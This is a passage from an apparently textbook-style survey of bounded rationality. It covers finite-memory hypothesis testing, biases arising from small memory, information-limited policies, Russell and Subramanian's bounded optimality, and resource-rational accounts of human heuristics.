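When one hypothesis is much more likely beforehand, an agent with little memory should ignore the evidence. Suppose the agent has the first coin 90% of the time. Always guessing the first coin gives an error rate of 10%. Hellman and Cover's general formula improves on this only if $g^{m-1}$ is more than the prior odds of 9 to 1, which takes at least four memory states. With four states the error rate falls only to about 9.9%, and with nine it falls to about 2.2%. So one more memory state can change the best policy from a constant guess to one that responds to evidence, even when it barely lowers the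 error rate.

### Randomness as a substitute for memory

The best machine needs randomness to decide when to leave an end state. Hellman and Cover (1971), in *On Memory Saved by Randomization*, prove that randomness can save an unlimited amount of memory. For any number of memory states, there are problems where every deterministic machine of that size does little better than chance, while a randomized machine with two states is almost always right.

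Suppose an agent must guess which of two coins it is watching, where the first lands tails once in 10,000 tosses and the second once in 100. An agent with two memory states can switch to guessing the second coin whenever it sees tails, and switch back after heads with probability 1/1000. It will be wrong about 9% of the time. A deterministic agent with two states can do only slightly better than chance. For example, an agent that remembers the last toss almost always remembers heads, whichever coin it is watching. A deterministic agent with more memory could count heads since the last tails, but it would need well over a hundred states to get its error rate down to 9% this way.

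The advantage of randomizing looks smaller if we measure memory in bits, since a hundred states take only about seven bits. Hellman (1972), in *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes*, proves that for each problem, a deterministic machine with some fixed number of extra bits can beat the best randomized machine, however large the randomized machine is. The number of extra bits depends on the problem, so this does not contradict the earlier result. For an agent with a large memory, the ability to randomize is equivalent to only a small fraction of its memory.

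These results assume that the agent always updates its memory by the same rule. Managoli and Prabhakaran (2026) point out in *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* that if the rule can change over time, three memory states are enough to make the error rate arbitrarily small. In effect, a clock provides additional memory, so a comparison of two agents' memories should count anything outside the agents that keeps track of time for them.

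Managoli and Prabhakaran also consider an adversary who picks the bias of each toss after seeing the agent's memory state. If the first coin's chance of heads can be anywhere from 60% to 90% and the second's anywhere from 10% to 40%, their theorem implies that a five-state agent can still approach an error rate of 0.165. The adversary does best by always using the biases closest to a fair coin. So Hellman and Cover's rule works for a wide range of coins, even if the designer does not know their exact biases. However, the rule assumes that the coin never changes. If someone swapped the coins, the agent could keep guessing the old one for a long time.

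### Biases from a small memory

A person who ignored contrary evidence in this way would seem biased. Wilson (2003) argues in *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing* that several well-known human biases might result from making the best use of a small memory.

In Wilson's model, a person receives a stream of high or low signals about which of two states the world is in. After each signal, the stream has a small chance of ending, and then the person must decide. With at least three memory states and a long expected stream, the best rule almost never leaves the two extreme memory states. From the other states, it moves up one after a high signal and down one after a low signal. This is essentially Hellman and Cover's machine, and the chance of a correct decision approaches the same limit as the expected stream gets longer. With five memory states and signals that are right 60%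 of the time, that limit is 83.5%.

Suppose two people each have four memory states and receive signals of this quality. The first starts by thinking there is a 40% chance that the world is in the high state, and the second thinks it is 60%. Both receive a low signal followed by two high ones. The first person goes straight to the bottom memory state and then probably ignores the two high signals, ending at 23%. The second goes down one memory state and then up two, ending in the top one at 77%. Each has become more confident in what they already thought. With unlimited memory, both would have raised their estimates, to 50% and 69%.

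Wilson compares this to a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, in which supporters and opponents of capital punishment read the same studies on whether it deters crime. Both groups became more convinced of their original view. The model shows that this pattern can be consistent with good use of a limited memory, but not that limited memory caused the experiment's results.

The same rule produces both overconfidence and underconfidence. Someone with three memory states who starts in the middle moves to the top after one high signal and is then 69% sure of the high state, when a perfect reasoner would be 60% sure. After ten high signals in a row, they are still 69% sure, when they should be 98% sure.

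If signals vary in strength, the best rule ignores all but the strongest signal on each side, because with so few memory states, weak evidence doesn't justify changing state. The later version of the article, *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing* (2014), lists salience, confirmation bias and polarization among the phenomena the best rule can explain.

Training can produce such biases without anyone designing them. *Recurrent neural networks with imperfect memory show confirmation bias* describes networks that saw a series of samples, judged which side of a boundary they came from, and then estimated the average of the distribution behind them. The experimenters trained the networks only to make accurate estimates. When memory was noisy, networks with access to their own earlier judgement learned to rely on it, which biased their estimates towards that judgement. They still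 made smaller errors than an unbiased comparison model without access to its judgement, because the judgement summarised the samples and so preserved some information that the noise had erased.

### A limit on information

A limit on information, like the pilot's one-bit radio link, restricts how much an agent's actions can depend on its situation. The usual measure of this dependence is the mutual information between state and action,

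$$I(S;A) = \sum_s P(s) \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\log_2\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{P(a)},$$

where $P(s)$ is how often each state occurs and $P(a)$ is how often the agent takes each action overall. If the agent acts the same way in every state, the mutual information is zero. If each of four equally common states has its own action and the agent always takes it, the mutual information is two bits. Psychologists who study this limit in people call the quantity policy complexity.

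Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. The agent wants to maximize its average reward while keeping the mutual information below some capacity $C$. We can replace the limit with a price on information, $1/\beta$, which is higher when the capacity is smaller. (The derivation is simpler if we measure information in natural logarithms.) The agent then maximizes

$$\sum_s P(s)\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\left[Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{P(a)}\right].$$

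Hold the overall frequencies $P(a)$ fixed for a moment. In each state, the best probabilities are those at which shifting a little probability from one action to another gains nothing. So $Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{P(a)}$ must be the same for every action the agent uses. Rearranging gives

$$\pi(a\mid s) \propto P(a)\,e^{\beta Q(s,a)}.$$

The frequencies in turn have to match the policy, so $P(a) = \sum_s P(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)$. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, a standard method, finds the solution by repeatedly computing a policy from the current frequencies, then new frequencies from that policy.

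The factor $P(a)$ favours habitual actions. If two actions would earn the same in some state, but the agent takes the first five times as often overall, it should also take the first five times as often in that state. A common action takes less information to select, because the agent can follow its habits without using information about the state. The reference policy here is the agent's own average behaviour, which changes as the policy does. Many reinforcement learning methods instead penalize departures from a reference policy that the designer fixes in advance.

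*Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression* (Lai and Gershman, 2024) illustrates this with three equally common situations and three possible actions. The first action is right in two situations, and the second is right in the other. If a right action earns 1 and a wrong one earns nothing, the best policy with no information is always to take the first action, which is right 67% of the time.

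At $\beta = \ln 4$, which corresponds to a capacity of about 0.2 bits, the best policy takes the first action 93% of the time when that action is right and 47% of the time when it is wrong. It never takes the third action. The policy chooses the right action 80% of the time. Without the factor $P(a)$, the formula becomes a softmax, a common rule for choosing better actions more often. At the same $\beta$, a softmax agent would choose the right action 67% of the time, no better than always taking the first action.

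As with the coin sorter, the best policy under an information limit depends on how common each situation is. If the third situation rose to 60% of the total, with 20% for each of the others, the same policy would be right only 69% of the time.

The example also shows that a tight limit need not make an agent more random, since the best policy here with no information is completely predictable. The best policy at a small capacity tends to be random when no action is a good default, for example when several situations are equally common and each has a different right action.

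### What one bit allows

Suppose an agent with a capacity of one bit faces four equally common situations, each with a different right action. How often it can choose the right action depends on what "a capacity of one bit" means.

If the limit is one bit of mutual information, all four actions are equally common, so the formula makes the agent equally accurate in every situation. If it is right with probability $p$ and spreads its errors evenly, the mutual information is

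$$2 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{3}.$$

This equals one bit when $p$ is about 0.81.

If the agent instead has to store a single bit about the situation and choose its action from that bit, it can be right at most 50% of the time. A bit has two values, and the agent can do no better than link each value to one action. It might then always be right in two of the situations and always wrong in the other two. If each value of the bit comes up in two of the situations, this policy also has exactly one bit of mutual information, but it gets less accuracy from it.

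The agent could close some of this gap by handling several situations together. Suppose it learns about two situations at once and stores two bits, which is still one bit per situation. It can use the two bits to record one of the four actions and take that action both times. In a quarter of cases, the same action is right in both situations, so the agent gets both right. Otherwise it records the right action for one situation and gets the other wrong. On average it is right $\frac14 \times 1 + \frac34 \times \frac12 = 62.5\%$ of the time. As the batches get longer, the best achievable accuracy approaches 81%.

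*The Reward-Complexity Trade-off in Schizophrenia* describes mutual information as the average number of bits needed to encode a policy with arbitrarily small error. Reaching this average generally requires encoding situations in long batches, which an agent cannot do if it must act before it sees the next situation. The 81% is therefore an upper limit for an agent that sends one bit at a time, like the pilot with the one-bit radio link. If we know only that an agent has "one bit" of capacity, we cannot tell whether its best policy recognizes two situations perfectly or all four imperfectly.

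An agent that considers only some of the available actions faces a similar limit. Liu and Gershman (2025), in *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*, point out that considering $N$ actions allows at most $\log_2 N$ bits of mutual information. They also show that the best policy over a shortlist can earn less than the best policy over all actions at the same mutual information. In the example above, an agent that considers only two of the four actions can be right at most half the time.

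### Evidence from people

Lai and Gershman tested whether people favour habitual actions as the formula predicts. They had 200 people learn online which of three keys to press for each of three images. In one task, one image appeared three times as often as each of the others, so its key became the most common response. When people got one of the other images wrong, they pressed the most common key more often than the remaining wrong key, although both were equally unlikely to earn a reward. The effect was small (0.25 standard deviations for one image and 0.15 for the other) and did not appear when all images were equally common.

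In another task, one key was right for all three images, and two of the images also had a second key that worked just as well. People preferred the shared key by about 0.3 standard deviations. They earned more reward than in a version where each image had its own key, and their responses depended less on the image.

Time pressure had a similar effect. When people had one second to respond instead of two, the mutual information between image and key fell by about half a standard deviation. They pressed the common key more often for the image where it was wrong, but did not make more errors of the opposite kind. We would expect this if less time means less information, whereas general carelessness should have increased both kinds of error.

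Two standard models of learning without an information cost did not predict these biases. But a simple tendency to repeat whatever one has pressed most often would produce much the same pattern, even in people who were not making good use of a limited capacity. Differences between people are better evidence that the habit is useful. In the task with one frequent image, people whose responses depended little on the image tended to gain more reward if they had a stronger bias (a correlation of 0.32). There was no clear relationship among those whose responses depended more on the image.

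People may not have a fixed capacity for processing information. Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025) found that people's choices best fit a model in which mental effort grows quadratically with the information used, so each additional bit takes more effort than the last. If so, people will attend more closely to the situation when more is at stake, and their habits will partly reflect how much effort they choose to make.

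### Learning with limited information

All these examples assume the agent already knows what each action is worth. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (Arumugam, Ho and colleagues, 2023) considers an agent that is still learning and is penalised for the information that passes from its beliefs to its actions.

In Thompson sampling, the agent draws a possible environment at random from its beliefs and takes the action that would be best there. It therefore tries each action with the probability it assigns to that action being best, which is a good way to explore. BLASTS, a version of this method, draws several possible environments and uses the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to weigh reward against information.

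In one simulation, an agent chose between three options. It expected average rewards of −1, 0 and 1 from them but was quite uncertain about each. When the penalty on information was small, the agent explored as Thompson sampling does. As the penalty grew, it stopped trying the option that looked worst, then the middle one, until it took only the option that looked best. An information limit can therefore make a learner settle into a habit before it has learned whether the habit is good.

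When the penalty for using information was extremely large, the simulated agent chose among the options at random. This can't be the best policy, because always taking the option that looks best also requires no information and has a higher expected reward. The agent probably chose randomly because the algorithm starts with all options equally probable and, when the penalty is that large, changes the probabilities very little in each round. A real agent might look random for the same reason, in which case its randomness would be a search gap and not a consequence of its limited capacity.

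A learner can also limit how much it tries to find out about its environment. *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* describes agents that aim to learn a simplified model of the environment instead of the true one. Suppose such an agent can acquire only $R$ bits and acts for $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each. Its expected regret, meaning the total return it loses compared with an optimal policy, is at most

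$$\sqrt{\bar\Gamma K R} + 2K(H+1)\sqrt{D(R)}.$$

Here $\bar\Gamma$ is a constant, and $D(R)$ is the smallest expected squared error in action values among models that can be learned from $R$ bits. A more detailed model increases the first term because it takes longer to learn, and reduces the second because it is more accurate.

Going from 100 episodes to 10,000 makes the first term ten times as large and the second a hundred times as large. The bound therefore suggests that a short-lived agent should settle for a simple model, while a long-lived one should learn more detail. What the simple model should contain depends on how its errors are measured. If errors count only when they affect the values of actions, the agent can leave out any feature of the environment that has no bearing on reward, however conspicuous it is. The agent's knowledge is then selected for its relevance to reward,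 but its model need not represent the process that assigns the reward.

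## Optimal programs for a machine with limited time

An agent with plenty of memory and information can still do badly if it thinks too slowly. The collision-avoidance system had one second between advisories, so a program that needed a minute to find the perfect turn would have been useless. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) propose a standard for agents whose thinking takes time. They judge an agent by its whole program, which they call bounded-optimal if no other program for the same machine does better in the given environments.

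### Four standards for a chess player

Russell and Subramanian compare bounded optimality with three older standards. Their example is a chess program that runs on an ordinary personal computer and plays grandmasters under tournament rules.

A perfectly rational player always makes the move with the highest expected score, given everything it has observed, including the clock. No program can play this way, because the clock runs while the program looks for the move. Some theories of ideal agents leave this problem out. The ideal agent AIXI, for example, considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions, and maximizes expected reward, but *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that it doesn't take its own computation into account.

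A calculatively rational player eventually finds the move that was correct when it started thinking. A program that searches every line of play to the end meets this standard, but it may take $10^{50}$ times too long and lose on time.

A metalevel-rational player finds the best combination of thinking and acting for each decision. In chess, it examines exactly the lines of play that lead to the best move it can find before the time limit. But working out which lines to examine is often harder than choosing a move, and it also takes time, which this standard does not count. If choosing the lines took no time, the player would usually make the perfectly rational move.

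A bounded-optimal player runs the best program for its machine. If the computer has 8 MB of program memory, or $2^{26}$ bits, it can hold $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Far fewer play legal chess, and at least one of those has the highest expected score against these opponents. The computer can run that program, although nobody knows which one it is.

### The definition

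Let $M$ be a machine and $\mathcal{L}_M$ the finite set of programs it can run. At each time step, the machine takes the latest observation and the program's internal state, runs the program for a moment, and produces a new internal state and an action. If the program is still computing, the action may be to do nothing.

A program $l$ running on $M$ therefore determines what the agent does after every possible sequence of observations. Russell and Subramanian call this the agent function, written $\text{Agent}(l, M)$. It is a policy in which slow thinking shows up as late action. A policy is feasible if some program carries it out on the machine:

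$$\text{Feasible}(M) = \{f : f = \text{Agent}(l, M) \text{ for some } l \in \mathcal{L}_M\}.$$

Many computable policies are not feasible. A policy is computable if some program eventually produces the right actions, but it is feasible only if a program produces them on time.

The designer scores the agent with a utility function, which assigns a number to the whole history of the environment, much as return does. If $p(E)$ is the probability of environment $E$, the bounded-optimal program is

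$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} \sum_{E} p(E)\, V(l, M, E),$$

where $V(l, M, E)$ is the utility that the program achieves in that environment. $\text{Feasible}(M)$ is thus a policy class, and a bounded-optimal program carries out the best policy in it. The representation gap is the difference in value between the perfectly rational agent and the bounded-optimal one.

Limits on memory fit the same definition. Russell and Subramanian's example is a theorem by Neyman about the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate. When players without such limits play a known number of rounds, the only equilibrium is for both to defect throughout. If the players are machines whose number of memory states is less than exponential in the number of rounds, there is also an equilibrium in which they essentially cooperate.

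### Deciding how long to think

When thinking takes effort, it is hard to say which problem an agent is supposed to solve. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) gives the example of someone deciding how much to save for retirement this year. Deliberating takes effort, so they also have to decide how to deliberate. Choosing a method of deliberation takes effort too, so they have to decide how to choose one, and the same reasoning adds another level each time.

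Bounded optimality avoids this regress because a program already includes all of the agent's thinking, at every level. Suppose a chess program spends a tenth of its time deciding which lines of play to examine. That time counts toward the program's total limit. If the program would win more games by spending less time on this decision, another program that does so has a higher value. The designer can compare the two by their results, without a separate theory of how long to spend deciding what to think about. Since the machine can run only finitely many programs, at least one of them is best.

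The designer still has to decide how long to look for a good program, and the definition gives no help with that.

In *Defining Intelligence* (2017), Russell concludes that the idea of a rational action makes no sense for a bounded agent. He argues that if an agent cannot calculate what it should do, there is no answer to what it should do in that case. We can only ask how to configure the agent so that it does best on average.

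Thorstad is wary of a related view, that an action is rational whenever a rational procedure produces it. Suppose someone books the first hotel room she finds that costs less than $150 and is within five miles of a conference. This can be a sensible way to choose, but it might lead her to reject an excellent $100 room six miles away and then take a barely adequate one for nearly $150. Thorstad thinks we should be able to approve of her procedure and still criticize her choice. Bounded optimality allows this because it ranks programs and does not imply that each of their actions is good. For instance, the coin sorter's best policy put 30% of the ambiguous coins in the wrong tray.

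### Known deadlines and fixed costs

Russell and Subramanian work out the best program for a simple machine that has a set of rules. Each rule takes the situation as input and outputs an action after a certain run time. A rule's quality is the expected reward of its action. A program is a list of rules, which the machine runs in order on the same input. When time is up, the machine takes the action given by the highest-quality rule it has finished.

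One of their examples has three rules:

| Rule | Quality | Run time |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.2 | 2 seconds |
| Middle | 0.5 | 5 seconds |
| Slow | 0.7 | 7 seconds |

If the deadline is fixed and the designer knows it, the best program runs only the best rule that finishes in time. With six seconds, that is the middle rule, and with eight, the slow rule. Running the quick rule first would not help, because the machine would discard its answer.

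If there is no deadline but each second reduces the payoff by a fixed amount $c$, as when a taxi is waiting, the best program is again a single rule, the one whose quality minus $c$ times its run time is highest. With $c = 0.05$, the slow rule scores $0.7 - 0.35 = 0.35$, the middle rule 0.25 and the quick rule 0.10.

### An uncertain deadline

Suppose instead that the deadline is equally likely to come at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds. A signal announces the deadline, and the machine has to answer immediately. If it has not finished running any rule, it earns nothing.

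The slow rule finishes in time only if the deadline comes after seven seconds, which has probability 0.3, so on its own it is worth $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$. The middle rule finishes in time with probability 0.5, so it is worth $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. The slow rule is the most accurate, but it is not the best program because it too often misses the deadline.

If the machine runs all three rules in order, they finish after 2, 7 and 14 seconds. It has only the quick rule's answer if the deadline comes between 2 and 7 seconds, and it has the middle rule's answer if the deadline comes later. The program is worth

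$$0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.25.$$

The slow rule never finishes, so it contributes nothing.

| Program | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Quick | 0.16 |
| Slow | 0.21 |
| Quick, then slow | 0.21 |
| Middle | 0.25 |
| Quick, then middle | 0.25 |
| Quick, then middle, then slow | 0.25 |

Running the quick rule before the middle one gives the machine an answer if the deadline comes between 2 and 5 seconds, a gain of $0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.06$. But it delays the middle rule by two seconds, so if the deadline comes between 5 and 7 seconds, the machine gets 0.2 instead of 0.5, a loss of $0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.06$. The gain and loss cancel exactly because each rule's quality is a tenth of its run time in seconds.

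If the quick rule's quality were slightly higher, at 0.3, running it before the middle rule would be worth 0.30, while the best single rule would still be worth 0.25. The best program would then start with the quick rule and replace its answer if there were time.

A faster machine can have a different best program for the same task. If the machine ran twice as fast, the slow rule would finish in 3.5 seconds and be worth $0.65 \times 0.7 = 0.455$, more than the middle rule, which would be worth 0.375.

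Urgency matters in the same way. *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 1987) considers a system that monitors a patient in intensive care and must decide whether to give a costly treatment, based on the probability that the patient has a certain condition. One way to estimate this probability is to run random simulations, which become quite precise if they have enough time. Another is to leave the less important connections out of the medical model, which improves the estimate faster at first but more slowly later. In Horvitz's illustration, the simulations are better if the patient can wait, and the simplified model is better if the patient suddenly becomes short of oxygen. Under severe time pressure, a stored default may be better than anything the system could compute.

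Horvitz was already using the term "bounded optimality" for a system that picks the best strategy, or sequence of strategies, from those available to it, taking into account the losses caused by delay. He also noted that designers would have to limit how much a system reasons about its own reasoning to avoid an infinite regress. Russell and Subramanian extended the comparison from a system's available strategies to every program the machine can run.

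### Sorting mail

Russell and Subramanian prove that there is always an optimal program in which neither quality nor run time decreases from one rule in the list to the next. They use this to construct an optimal program step by step, without trying every order of the rules, in time proportional to $n^2L$, where $n$ is the number of rules and $L$ is their total run time.

The method was tested on a simulated mail sorter, which has to read the zip code on each letter and send it to a bin before the next letter arrives. An existing machine used a single neural network. The simulated sorter could choose from forty, and the slower networks were more accurate. A network that took one second read 59% of zip codes correctly, and one that took three seconds read 93%. The simulated sorter could also reject a letter without spending any time on it.

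The best sequence of networks and the best single network both peaked at about six letters per minute. At that rate, the sequence earned about 7% more than the single network, with no additional computing power. Its advantage grew when the arrival times varied more. Russell and Subramanian suggest that bounded agents should have "a variety of default behaviours of graded sophistication", since agents in realistic environments face many kinds of unexpected demands.

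The designer may also have to learn the rules and their qualities from experience. Suppose each learned rule is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible rule with the same run time, and each estimate of a rule's quality is off by at most $\varepsilon_q$. Then the program that looks best by these estimates is within $\varepsilon + 2\varepsilon_q$ of the bounded-optimal program. The estimation error counts twice because the designer may overrate the chosen program and underrate a better one. Like other agnostic guarantees, this bound limits only the search gap.

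### Allowing for a faster machine

A program can fail to be strictly bounded optimal merely because another program saves a single instruction. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a looser standard, modelled on how computer scientists compare algorithms while ignoring constant factors in speed.

Let $V^*(l, M, n)$ be the lowest value that program $l$ achieves on machine $M$ in any environment of complexity $n$, and let $kM$ be a version of the machine that is $k$ times as fast. The program is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are constants $k$ and $n_0$ such that

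$$V^*(l, kM, n) \ge V^*(l', M, n)$$

for every rival program $l'$ and every $n > n_0$. In other words, with a machine $k$ times as fast, the program's worst result is at least as good as any rival's on the original machine, once the environments are complex enough. Another version uses average results instead of the worst ones, and either version can allow extra memory instead of extra speed.

Under this looser standard, a single program can work for every deadline. It runs whatever would be best with a deadline of one second, then two seconds, then four, and so on, doubling each time. With the three rules above, it does nothing at first, runs the quick rule twice, and then runs the slow rule.

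On a machine four times as fast, this universal program's answer at any time is at least as good as the best answer any program could have by then on the original machine. For any time $t$, one of the doubling deadlines lies between $t$ and $2t$. Running everything up to and including the program for that deadline takes less than $4t$ on the original machine, so it takes less than $t$ on the fast one. If the program is penalised for each second it runs instead of having a deadline, it also needs to be given the quality of answer at which to stop.

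With the deadline spread evenly over ten seconds, the universal program is worth about 0.55 on the fast machine, compared with 0.25 for the best program on the original machine. On the original machine, the universal program is worth only 0.16, because it wastes time repeating the quick rule and the slow rule would not finish until the eleventh second.

The standard is therefore a poor measure of how well a program performs on the machine it actually has. If $k$ is 1,000, the program may be far too slow to be useful. A general procedure and a heuristic could both be asymptotically bounded-optimal even though one performs much better on the agent's own hardware.

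### Whether the program represents the utility function

Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as part of the designer's problem, external to the agent. They write that some agents may represent it explicitly, but that this is "by no means required". A program's value depends only on what it does and when, so two programs that always take the same actions at the same times are equally good, whatever they represent.

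The mail sorter does not need such a representation. The designer uses the networks' qualities to order them, and the machine then only has to keep the latest answer. It does not have to store the fact that a correctly sorted letter is worth 1.

Another program might store the value of each outcome and use it to choose a bin. This could be worth the time if the penalty for misrouting a letter changed from day to day and the machine could observe the change. If the penalty stayed the same, the calculation might only slow the machine down. Which program is better depends on the machine and the environments, so neither is boundedly optimal by definition.

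### Objections

Bounded-optimal programs are usually unknown. Russell and Subramanian had not identified the best chess program for an 8 MB computer, for example. Even finding the best list of rules can be hard. They cite John Binder's proof that if a designer can learn about the deadline only by asking how likely it is to come before a given time, any method of finding the best list needs exponentially many questions in the worst case.

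In the 2017 interview, Russell defends the idea by arguing that researchers can start with very restricted machines and environments, solve the problem there, and go on to harder cases. The standard is also useful for comparing two programs when nobody knows the best one. But we can't assume that a trained agent is bounded-optimal. The two-state agent learned in training to always go left, even though a much better policy was available to it.

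Explaining behaviour after the fact carries a related danger. Russell observes that many people now reinterpret human irrationality as bounded optimality. He says that, with enough assumptions, one can show that people's mistakes come from a program that suits their hardware well. But a theorist who is free to choose the assumptions could make almost any mistake look optimal. The explanation is much more convincing when there is independent evidence of the limits. The same applies to resource rationality, which uses similar ideas to study human thinking.

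Another objection is that the best program depends on the machine and on how often each environment occurs. *Bounded optimality*, a page on Horvitz's website, accepts this and says that each set of constraints defines its own class of bounded optimality. A standard for real agents probably has to work this way, since the middle rule is better on the slow machine and the slow rule is better on the fast one.

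Russell and Subramanian speculate that good designs, in the asymptotic sense, will stay much the same across a fairly wide range of speeds and memory sizes, provided the machine is not too small or too powerful. On a very small machine, a slight change in speed or size can greatly change the best design. If they are right, a rough description of an agent's hardware is least useful for predicting its best program when the agent's limits are very tight.

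Bounded optimality also implies little about a program's inner structure. Russell and Subramanian chose not to require that an agent plan or reason, so that the definition would also cover agents that do well without doing either. They expect the best designs may be "rather arcane". The best programs in their theorem do have some structure, going from quick and crude rules to slow and accurate ones, but only because every program on their machine has to be a list of rules.

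Later work tries to infer more about an agent's internal structure from its performance. *General agents contain world models* (2025) argues that an agent must contain a model of its environment if it performs well enough on many different goals, some of which take several steps. The paper measures performance by a failure rate $\delta$, which limits how far the agent's chance of achieving a goal can fall below that of an optimal agent, and by the maximum depth $n$ of the goals for which this limit holds.

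A bounded-optimal agent need not meet that condition. The mail sorter has one goal, and its best program could be useless for any other.

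## When simple rules are the best use of limited resources

Psychologists have applied bounded optimality to people, whose thinking also takes time and effort. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, propose that researchers can often work out how people think by assuming that they use the strategies with the best balance of expected reward and the cost of thinking. This view is called resource rationality. The best strategy for a single decision is

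$$h^* = \arg\max_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \Big( \mathbb{E}[u(\text{result})] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}(t_h, \rho, \lambda)] \Big).$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of strategies the person's brain can carry out, and $u$ measures how good the resulting decision is. The cost term depends on how long the strategy takes ($t_h$), which mental resources it ties up ($\rho$), and how much those resources would be worth if used for something else ($\lambda$).

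Suppose someone is choosing from a large number of flats, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and evaluating each one takes effort worth 0.02. If the best flat so far has value $x$, evaluating another improves on it by $(1-x)^2/2$ on average. This is more than the effort as long as $x$ is below 0.8, so the best strategy is to take the first flat worth at least 0.8. On average, this takes five evaluations and finds a flat worth 0.9, or 0.8 after subtracting the effort. Someone who evaluated twenty flats and took the best would get one worth about 0.95 on average, but only 0.55 after subtracting the effort.

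In the 1950s, Herbert Simon proposed that people often take the first option that is good enough, which he called satisficing. He argued that a good strategy has to suit both the environment and the limits of the mind. Resource-rational analysis adds a way to calculate what counts as good enough. If evaluating a flat took effort worth only 0.005, for example, the flat hunter should keep looking until they find one worth at least 0.9.

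The flat hunter doesn't have to do this calculation. Lieder and Griffiths think evolution and learning have already found good strategies for most of our decisions, so we can simply use them.

A resource-rational analysis has five steps. Researchers describe the problem and its ideal solution, then propose which strategies the mind might use and how much of its limited resources each would use. They find the best of these strategies and compare its predictions with what people do. If the predictions are wrong, they revise their assumptions about the problem or the mind's limits and try again, unless those assumptions are already realistic enough.

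Gerd Gigerenzer and others have developed Simon's ideas in a different direction. According to their theory of ecological rationality, people have a toolbox of simple heuristics that exploit the structure of natural environments. Proponents of this theory accept, as in resource rationality, that a heuristic can be good in one environment and bad in another, but they reject the idea that people optimize under constraints. One of their arguments, described by Binz, Gershman and colleagues in *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*, is that working out the best time to stop searching can be as hard as finding the best option. This is a problem only if people have to work it out during the decision. If learning or evolution has already solved it, we can use the optimum to predict which heuristic people will use.

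### Less to compute or less to learn

Take-the-best is one of the best-known heuristics in the toolbox. Someone choosing between two films could start with the cue that best predicts which films they like, such as the average rating. If the films tie on that cue, the person moves on to the next best cue, and picks a film as soon as one cue favours it. This saves computation because they never have to weigh the remaining cues.

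A simple rule can also predict better because you have less to estimate. Suppose that winning an award raises your enjoyment of a film by 0.2, not winning one lowers it by 0.2, and everything else about films adds random variation with variance 1. If you estimate the effect of awards from $n$ films, the error in your estimate adds $1/n$ to the average squared error of your predictions. Ignoring awards adds $0.2^2 = 0.04$. So you will predict better by ignoring awards if you have seen fewer than 25 films.

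A supercomputer using the same estimate would make the same errors, so they aren't due to the limits of your brain. The supercomputer could do better by starting from a sensible guess about how much awards usually matter and adjusting it gradually. When data are scarce, a simple rule can therefore beat a complex rule that fits the data too closely, but it can't beat the best possible use of the evidence.

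Comparisons on real problems mix these two advantages together. Binz and colleagues describe a study of twenty such problems by Czerlinski and colleagues, in which take-the-best was about as accurate as logistic regression, a standard statistical method for weighing cues. That study scored the methods partly on the data used to fit them. When later researchers scored them only on new data, take-the-best did better than the more complex methods. These scores did not penalise computation, so savings in computation can't explain the result. An agent with a faster processor would have less reason to use rules that save computation, but it might still need more data to do better than take-the-best.

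*Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) gives a further reason to stop after a few cues. The paper assumes an agent that minimizes expected free energy, a quantity from a theory of how brains handle uncertainty. If the agent is unsure enough about how reliable the cues are, additional cues eventually increase this quantity. The best policy is then to use the cues in the same order as take-the-best and stop when another cue would increase it. This result depends on the agent's objective. An ideal agent maximizing expected reward can't lose on average from a cue that takes no resources to check, because it can always ignore the cue.

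### Training a network to be simple

Binz and colleagues asked which heuristics, if any, would emerge in a network that had to make good decisions with a limited description length, the number of bits needed to specify the network. In each task, the network chose ten times between two options. Each option had four numerical features, and the better option was usually the one with the higher weighted sum of these features. The weights stayed the same within a task but changed between tasks, so the network had to learn them from feedback after each choice.

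Training across many such tasks taught the network a method for learning the weights. Its parameters $\Theta$ were then fixed, and it adapted to each new task only through the internal state it carried from choice to choice. The training minimized

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t -\log p(\text{correct answer}_t)\Big] + \beta\,\text{KL}\big(q(\Theta)\,\|\,p(\Theta)\big).$$

The left-hand term penalizes the network for giving the correct answer a low probability. The right-hand term measures how far the distribution $q$ over the network's parameters departs from a fixed starting distribution $p$, and can be interpreted as the network's description length. Since $p$ favours parameters of zero, a high $\beta$ leaves the network with few working connections.

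The researchers trained separate networks for three environments. In the first, the features always came in order of importance, but a high value could be good or bad. In the second, high values were always good, but the order of importance was unknown. In the third, the order was unknown and a high value could be good or bad. They then looked at the weights each network gave the features.

| What the agent knows | Strategy of the limited network | People whose choices fit best |
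|---|---|---|
| Order of importance | Use only the most important feature | 23 of 28 |
| High values are good | Add up all the features equally | 24 of 24 |
| Neither | Weigh the features separately | 22 of 27 |

It makes sense that these kinds of help lead to different heuristics. An agent that knows only the order of importance has to learn whether a high value is good or bad for each feature it uses, so if it uses one feature, it has to learn this only once. If the agent already knows that high values are good, it can add up all four features without learning anything.

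Networks trained without a limit on description length leaned towards the same heuristics at the start of a task, but increasingly weighed the features separately as the task went on. The limited networks kept using the heuristics. In these tasks, scarce data can therefore explain why an agent starts with a simple rule, but the limit on complexity explains why it keeps using the rule when it has more evidence.

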